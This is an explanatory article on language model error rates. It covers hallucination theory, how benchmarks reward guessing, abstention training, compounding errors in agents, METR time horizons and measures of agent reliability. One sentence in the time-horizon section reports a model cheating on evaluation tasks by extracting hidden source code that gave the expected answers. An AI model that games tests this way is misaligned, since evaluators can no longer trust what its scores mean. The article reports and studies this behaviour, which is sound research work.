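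The split into two gaps is exact only if the prompt and all the missing context together fully determine the output. It also needs a clear boundary between the two kinds of context, which is hard to draw. For example, Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable but aesthetic judgement as subjective, although a model could ask a particular reader about either.

The result also depends on what counts as success. Many different programs meet the same specification, so Majumdar judges code by whether it works, and on that standard its ceiling is 1. A similar allowance can remove the limit for other tasks. Majumdar proves that, for an output of L tokens from a vocabulary of V,

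$$\text{failure rate} \ge \frac{H(Y) - \log_2(2M)}{L \log_2 V} - R^*$$

where M is the largest number of target answers that a single output could count as matching. Take 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, with H(Y) at 60 bits and R* at 0.2. If only an exact match counts, M is 1 and at least 39% of outputs must fail. If M is 2⁴⁰, the right-hand side is negative and the formula sets no limit. A poem that has to match one particular poem will almost always fail, but a request for any good limerick about a cat may not.

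As evidence, Majumdar compares tests on which the best models' scores have bunched together. The scores had bunched near 100% in mathematics, but well below the maximum on most writing tests and some question-answering tests. This fits the theory, but faulty answer keys, inconsistent judges or weaknesses shared by the models could produce the same pattern. Majumdar acknowledges that the ceiling can't be observed directly and that estimating it from limited data remains an open problem.

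## Why language models state falsehoods

When a language model lacks the answer to a question, it often gives a specific, plausible and false answer instead of saying so. Researchers call this a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

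"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a two-part explanation. Pretraining produces some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could remove them, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### From judging statements to making them

A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones can't reliably write only true ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by using the language model as a classifier.

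Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Suppose that the training text contains no errors. Now set up a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are random picks from E. A language model can take this test without further training, because it gives every text a probability. Its verdict is "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and "error" otherwise. The theorem is

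$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates contains an error, and err_iiv is the model's error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's output has a probability above the threshold and how often real text does.

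The proof covers the two mistakes a classifier can make. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other mistake is to reject a valid text. Suppose a fraction b of real text falls below the threshold. Rejecting it adds b/2 to the test error. At least b − δ of the model's own output also falls below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that output can be valid, because there are |V| valid texts and the model gives each one below the threshold a probability of at most 1/|E|. So at least b − |V|/|E| − δ of the model's output must be wrong. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

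The same formula holds for questions if V and E contain the valid and wrong answers to each one. Suppose people ask about 100 birthdays equally often, and the right date always follows in real text. A model puts all its probability on the right date for 80 people and spreads it evenly over all 365 days for the other 20. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so the threshold is 1/364. The classifier accepts the right dates for the 80 people and rejects every date for the other 20, since 1/365 is just below the threshold. It wrongly rejects 20% of the valid answers, which make up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.1, and δ is zero. "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, so |V| is 2. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.2 − 2/364, or 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

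### Why the proof needs calibration

A model that said "I don't know" about the 20 unknown people would make no errors. The theorem allows this because all of that model's output would be above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text. δ would then be 0.2, and the lower limit would drop below zero.

Pretraining penalizes the abstaining model because it rewards predicting what people write, and people who write about a birthday usually state the date. For each of the 20 unknown people, the guessing model has a cross-entropy loss of log 365, or 5.9. The abstaining model gives the true date a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite.

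Kalai and colleagues show more generally that δ is the size of the loss's slope when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some small rescaling would lower the loss, and a flexible enough model would normally learn it in training. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The theorem therefore applies most directly to base models. Nakkiran and colleagues showed in experiments that post-training can break calibration, and a model that never states falsehoods would have to be miscalibrated in cases like this one.

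### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as how to form a plural, follow a pattern that a model can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can learn only the ones that appear in its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose a training set mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we take out one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that nothing left in the data gives that birthday. The next mention from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being new to the model. This 20% is the singleton rate, sr. For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

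$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is about 12 points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million. So if 20% of 100 million examples are singletons and δ is zero, a base model will be wrong at least 18% of the time. They also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this limit by memorising every fact it has seen and guessing the rest.

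The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. The model can memorise the birthdays of the 200 people it saw once, and these singletons are used only to estimate how often people with unseen birthdays come up. The result assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it.

A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few errors. Models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear many times in training text. But they have often invented books and articles, although people usually mention a publication in several places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles compared with a database, which would make these inventions a case of approximation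 error.

An old type of language model predicts each word from only the previous two, and this limit can cause large errors. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when Kalai and colleagues asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models receive text as tokens, not letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and got the right answer.

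### How grading rewards a guess

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if each error costs 1 point |
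|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. So the original gap in accuracy came from o4-mini's greater willingness to guess, not greater knowledge.

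In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" would probably earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing some hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

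This shows what the tests reward, but not how much those rewards contribute to hallucination in current models. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the SimpleQA questions even though its developer faced the same leaderboards as other developers. Some newer tests also penalize false statements. When the testing company Artificial Analysis scores its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, it gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

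### Telling a model the price of an error

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q - t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The comparison is like the one that decided whether Bottman and Oblomkov's models bluffed about bugs. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer:

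| Target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The first version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%. The *Nature* version gives the correct figure of 3.)

Schools have long used penalties for wrong answers. Telling the model the penalty before it answers is new, and it lets the same model guess in a quiz and decline to answer where mistakes have serious consequences. If a test doesn't state the penalty, no single rule for when to answer can be best for every possible penalty, unless the model is always right.

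Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models of late 2025 and a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, it raised every model's score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had refused every question. Telling a model the penalty therefore doesn't ensure that it judges its own confidence well.

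### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that nobody can build a language model that never hallucinates. They define a "formal world" in which a computable function f gives the single correct output for every input, and count any other output as a hallucination. They then construct a function that defeats every model on a list:

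| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Correct answer | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The correct answer to question n is one more than model n's answer, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on, however long the list of models. The list can include every stage of a model's training, so more training doesn't prevent these errors. If the correct answer to question n instead differs from the answers of all the first n models, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

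The proof is valid, but the function it uses to define correct answers depends on what the models output, and nobody needs to know such a function. Like the second no-free-lunch theorem described earlier, the proof shows that every model fails at some task, though not necessarily one anyone cares about. Its definition of hallucination also includes "I don't know" unless that happens to be the correct output.

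Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argue that once a model answers a question outside its training data, it hallucinates "in some formal world". This is a very low bar for hallucination, because even a model that answers "11" to an unseen "3 + 8" is wrong in a world where the function gives 12. They also note that their general theorem doesn't apply to models that get information from outside sources, such as a database.

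*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses a question that people might actually ask, whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of the correct answers for those programs would produce such an algorithm. So any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

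The theorem allows only those two answers. A system could instead run the program for a million steps, answer "it stops" if it stops, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never be wrong, though it would leave infinitely many questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model can't store unlimited facts, but such a model could still answer from the facts it has and decline to answer other questions.

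A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error in practice. If the first question comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and each later one half as often as the one before, a model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth makes about one error per million questions asked. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states this side of the debate in its title.

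Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, work out sums such as 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

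The example shows that not every system must state falsehoods, but the database is much less useful than a language model. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The two sides can both be right, because no system can answer everything correctly, but a system that answers less can avoid stating falsehoods. The important question for a useful assistant is how many right answers it must give up to avoid wrong ones.

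### What current models do

AA-Omniscience measures this trade-off with difficult factual questions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. The first edition, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Only three models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at the time, 39% each, and hallucination rates of 64% and 81%.

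Version 1.1, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier scores. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), 67. About 12% of its answers are therefore wrong, and the other 9% are partial answers or refusals. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

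It would be a mistake to compare the 4% with the 12%. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model didn't get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model that is seldom wrong can still have a high rate. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and 8% wrongly, and leaves 2% unanswered, has a hallucination rate of 80%. One with 40% right, 24% wrong and 36% unanswered has a rate of 40%, although it gives three times as many wrong answers. A model also doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest, at 8%.

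The Gemini models answer at most 4% of all questions incorrectly, but they also answer fewer correctly than Claude does. The three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, all belong to settings of Claude Fable 5.2. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would have beaten that score of 64 if it had answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly.

Which behaviour is better depends on the cost of an error. Compare Claude Fable 5.2 with an invented cautious model that gets 60% right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, so that 1.6% of its answers are wrong:

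| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | −29 | 46 |

Claude might well abstain more often if its instructions stated a higher penalty, so the last two rows may understate what it could do.

Small differences between published hallucination rates may be noise. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in the launch post for its Astra model, then changed the figure during the launch. A spokesperson said most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as the rate itself.

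### Training models to abstain

Developers can also use the penalty as a reward in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed because their model behaved almost the same way whatever the target was.

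He and colleagues trace the failure to how GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with 2 right answers and 6 wrong ones, a wrong answer earns −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9. After the division, the advantages are 1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards, and few groups contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

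Without the division, the advantages are 1.5 and −0.5 at the lower target, and 7.5 and −2.5 at the higher one. The model can learn the difference, but the high targets can dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore gradually shrank all the rewards for high targets during training. This leaves the best decision at each target unchanged, because every reward at that target is multiplied by the same positive number.

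As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. These averages over eight benchmarks imply that wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers from 55% to 41%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its 81% accuracy was still well short of 90%.

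Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training with penalties can also make a model stop answering altogether. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and it gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 3 for a wrong one. Answering everything averages −0.6 points, so training makes the model less likely to answer. Because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, it also becomes less likely to answer a question it would get right 95% of the time, even though answering that question averages 0.8 points.

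The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent a model from ceasing to answer. If P is the probability of answering, both the reward's push on the decision to answer and the penalty's pull back towards the starting model are proportional to P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when P is 0.01, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets little push to start again. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.6 towards zero, which looks like progress. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve within the first ten steps of training.

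To avoid this, some methods adjust the reward for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies agents that search for information, bases that reward on how often an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly, and lowers it when the model abstains too often. *CalibraRL* (2026) estimates the model's reliability on a question from the right and wrong answers in a group, and uses the estimate to reward abstentions.

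Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. Their model always answers and states its confidence, and its reward combines correctness with a Brier score for that confidence. In their experiments, this improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together. The operator then sets a confidence threshold and withholds answers below it, so a quiz game and a hospital could use the same model with different thresholds.

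## What an error rate means for a system in use

An error rate is usually an average over separate questions or tasks. In use, a system may have to get many steps right in a row, and some of its mistakes do far more harm than others. A 1% error rate can therefore be excellent in one application and too high to be useful in another.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent has to carry out 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and a single failed step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the whole job succeeds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. For an error probability ε per step and n steps, the formula is

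$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a job ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

This formula assumes that all tokens are equally likely to be wrong and that all errors are independent and permanent. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have used it to argue that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail at long outputs. With a 1% error rate per token, a 1,000-token text would be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts. Models often write much longer texts that hold together, so the formula must leave something out.

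Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are easy to predict from the text around them, while a few key tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical connection, decide whether the answer is right. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

$$P(\text{success}) \approx (1-e_{key})^k\,(1-e_{non})^{n-k}$$

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest.

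Concentrating the errors on a few steps doesn't help by itself. If 10 steps out of 100 have a 10% risk each and the other 90 have none, the job succeeds 35% of the time, slightly less than with a 1% risk at every step. It helps when longer jobs add few hard steps. If doubling the job to 200 steps adds only two hard ones, the success rate falls to 28%, compared with 13% for a 1% risk at every step.

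Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, and may stop growing. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that key tokens are rare. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. But if that share stayed at 9%, the number of key tokens would grow in proportion to length, and the chance of success would still fall exponentially. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on one benchmark.

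*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system with a fixed job, such as reviewing one type of contract, keeps failing in the same few ways, so developers can fix them one by one. It cites a study of 14 models in which two error types made up 86% of failures on a programming test. However, one of the two was AssertionError, which only records that a program gave the wrong output, so it can cover many different mistakes. The paper also accepts that no finite list of fixes covers every possible task, and that long jobs stay difficult if the number of hard decisions grows with their length.

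Errors aren't independent either, because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose half of all jobs carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2% risk at each step. The average risk is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step jobs succeed, compared with 37% if every job had a 1% risk at each step. Among the hard jobs, only 13% succeed.

Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps end in an uncorrected error, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Programming agents can often do this, because a failed test or an error message exposes the mistake. Repair is harder after an agent has sent a payment or deleted a file. A mistake the agent misses stays in its context, where later steps may build on it.

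### How success changes with the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length. The 80% horizon is the length at which that curve passes through 80%.

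In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The ratio was 5.5 for GPT-5 and about 14 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the success rate falls more gradually with task length than the simple compounding formula predicts. Even so, a model that can often finish a day's work may still fail one in five hour-long tasks.

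This is at least partly because tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve would put its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, but the curve may have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks hardly get harder for models as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

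Horizons have kept growing quickly. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for the years since 2019.

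The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a later estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

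Cheating can also distort a measured time horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

Horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for running models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure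 and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction, not a METR measurement. Some of the companies' real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses. But METR warns that its own tasks are cleaner than most paid work, because they are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. The November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

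### Two systems that are right 90% of the time

Suppose two systems each handle 100 kinds of request, all equally common. System A always succeeds at 90 kinds and always fails at the other 10. System B has a 10% chance of failing on each request.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Success rate when the majority of three attempts decides | 90% | 97% |
| Users who make the same kind of request 20 times and never see a failure | 90% | 12% |

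An operator can find the ten kinds of request that system A fails on by trying every kind of request once. System A is then easier to manage, because people can handle those ten kinds instead. The same test on system B also finds about ten failures, but they don't help the operator predict which requests will fail next.

System B gains more from repetition. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which taking the majority answer from several attempts raised scores on primary-school mathematics by 17.9 points. They note that voting helps little when a model lacks a fact, because every attempt tends to go wrong in the same way.

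Fixed failures can be worse for the people they affect. Someone who needs one of the ten kinds of request that system A always fails will never get help from it, however often they try. If those requests became more common, system A's success rate would also fall, while system B's would stay at 90%. GPT-5 showed some of both patterns on METR's tasks.

### A study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measured such differences in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. Tau-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used the 26 tasks that remained after excluding faulty ones. Every agent attempted every task five times.

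They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task under the same conditions | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated tool faults | High scores for formats and faults, uneven ones for wording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Better calibration, but little progress in picking out failures |
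| Safety | Had another model look for broken rules and judge their severity | Fewer violations in recent models |

If an agent succeeds in a fraction p̂ of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-one split scores 0.36, and a three-two split scores 0.04. Over many attempts, system A would score 1 and system B 0.64. The full consistency score also covers whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of computation each time. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

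Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* puts outcome consistency between 0.55 and 0.87 for the 15 agents. The preprint gave a lower range, 30% to 75%, because its formula scored a task zero unless all five results agreed. Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their behaviour more variable.

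An agent can get a high consistency score by failing repeatedly. The least accurate agent succeeded at only 17% of tasks but scored 0.80 because it failed most tasks on every attempt. Under the formula, an agent with accuracy a also can't have an average consistency below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.44 for the 17% agent, zero for one that is right half the time and 0.36 for one that is right 80% of the time. Comparing the consistency of weak and strong models can therefore be misleading.

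Comparing a model with its predecessor is more informative. The tracker reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Reliability improved a little on tau-bench, where the more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models. But a well-calibrated agent may still be unable to identify its own failures, for example if it reports its average success rate as its confidence on every task. Rabanser and colleagues also measured discrimination, the probability that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.5. The most accurate agent, which was right 80% of the time, scored only 0.54, tied for the lowest of the 15 agents.

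Agents also recovered well from simulated tool faults such as timeouts, and this kind of recovery makes errors compound less. But the test may have been too easy. The simulator introduced faults into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the testing software retries each failed call up to three times. If the test ran that way, only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still caused trouble for many models.

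On safety, each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on tau-bench, and serious violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one software framework per benchmark, when another might have given different results. A language model judged the safety violations and could make mistakes. The choice of metrics was partly subjective. Where possible, the researchers turned off random sampling of tokens, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

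### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

One view is that developers should just raise accuracy and reliability will follow, since an agent that never fails is consistent and can safely report full confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but argue that current agents are too far from perfect for it to matter. At 80% accuracy, one agent may always fail at the same tasks while another fails at different ones each time. The formula for minimum consistency supports both sides. An agent with 80% accuracy can score as low as 0.36, but one with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96. High accuracy therefore rules out much inconsistency, but it doesn't limit the damage that the remaining 1% of errors can cause.

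Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, estimate that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate problem. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach this. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they reject the forecast they get by extending the current trend in a straight line, which is 100% reliability in about three years. Their view is a judgement about the future, not a result of the study, whose newest models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

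Consistency isn't always desirable either. A tool for brainstorming that produced the same ideas every time would score well and be of little use.

### What testing can prove

A system that passes 100 tests without a failure may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible:

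$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes all n tests, the rule of three gives 3/n as an upper bound on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. A system with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
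| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

An agent would therefore have to pass between 3,000 and 300,000 tests without a failure to show that it reaches the 99.9% to 99.999% success rate Rabanser and colleagues have in mind. If it fails one of n tests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n. If developers then fix that failure and repeat the same tests, passing them all no longer supports the bound for zero failures, because the developers have adjusted the system to those tests.

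The tests also have to be independent. An agent that succeeded in all five runs of all 26 tau-bench tasks would have 130 successes, which would put an upper bound of 2.3% on its failure rate if the runs were independent. But if the agent does nearly the same thing on every run, the repeats add little information, and the 26 tasks alone support a bound of only about 11%.

Testing cannot confirm very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by testing would take 3 billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Certification in such fields therefore also requires consistent behaviour and limits on how severe a failure can be.

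A bound covers only the system and conditions tested, and the system includes the software around the model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results that ARC Prize verified for GPT-6.2 Astra on its reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one. The perfect score shows what the model can do with suitable software, but someone using the standard set-up would not have seen that performance.

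Faulty answer keys and unnoticed failures can make a bound on a system's error rate too high or too low. Testing can fully determine the error rate only when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all and the system always responds to the same input in the same way.

### Comparing machines with people

People make mistakes too, so a system with a substantial error rate may still do better than they do. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The analysis found that its taxis were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

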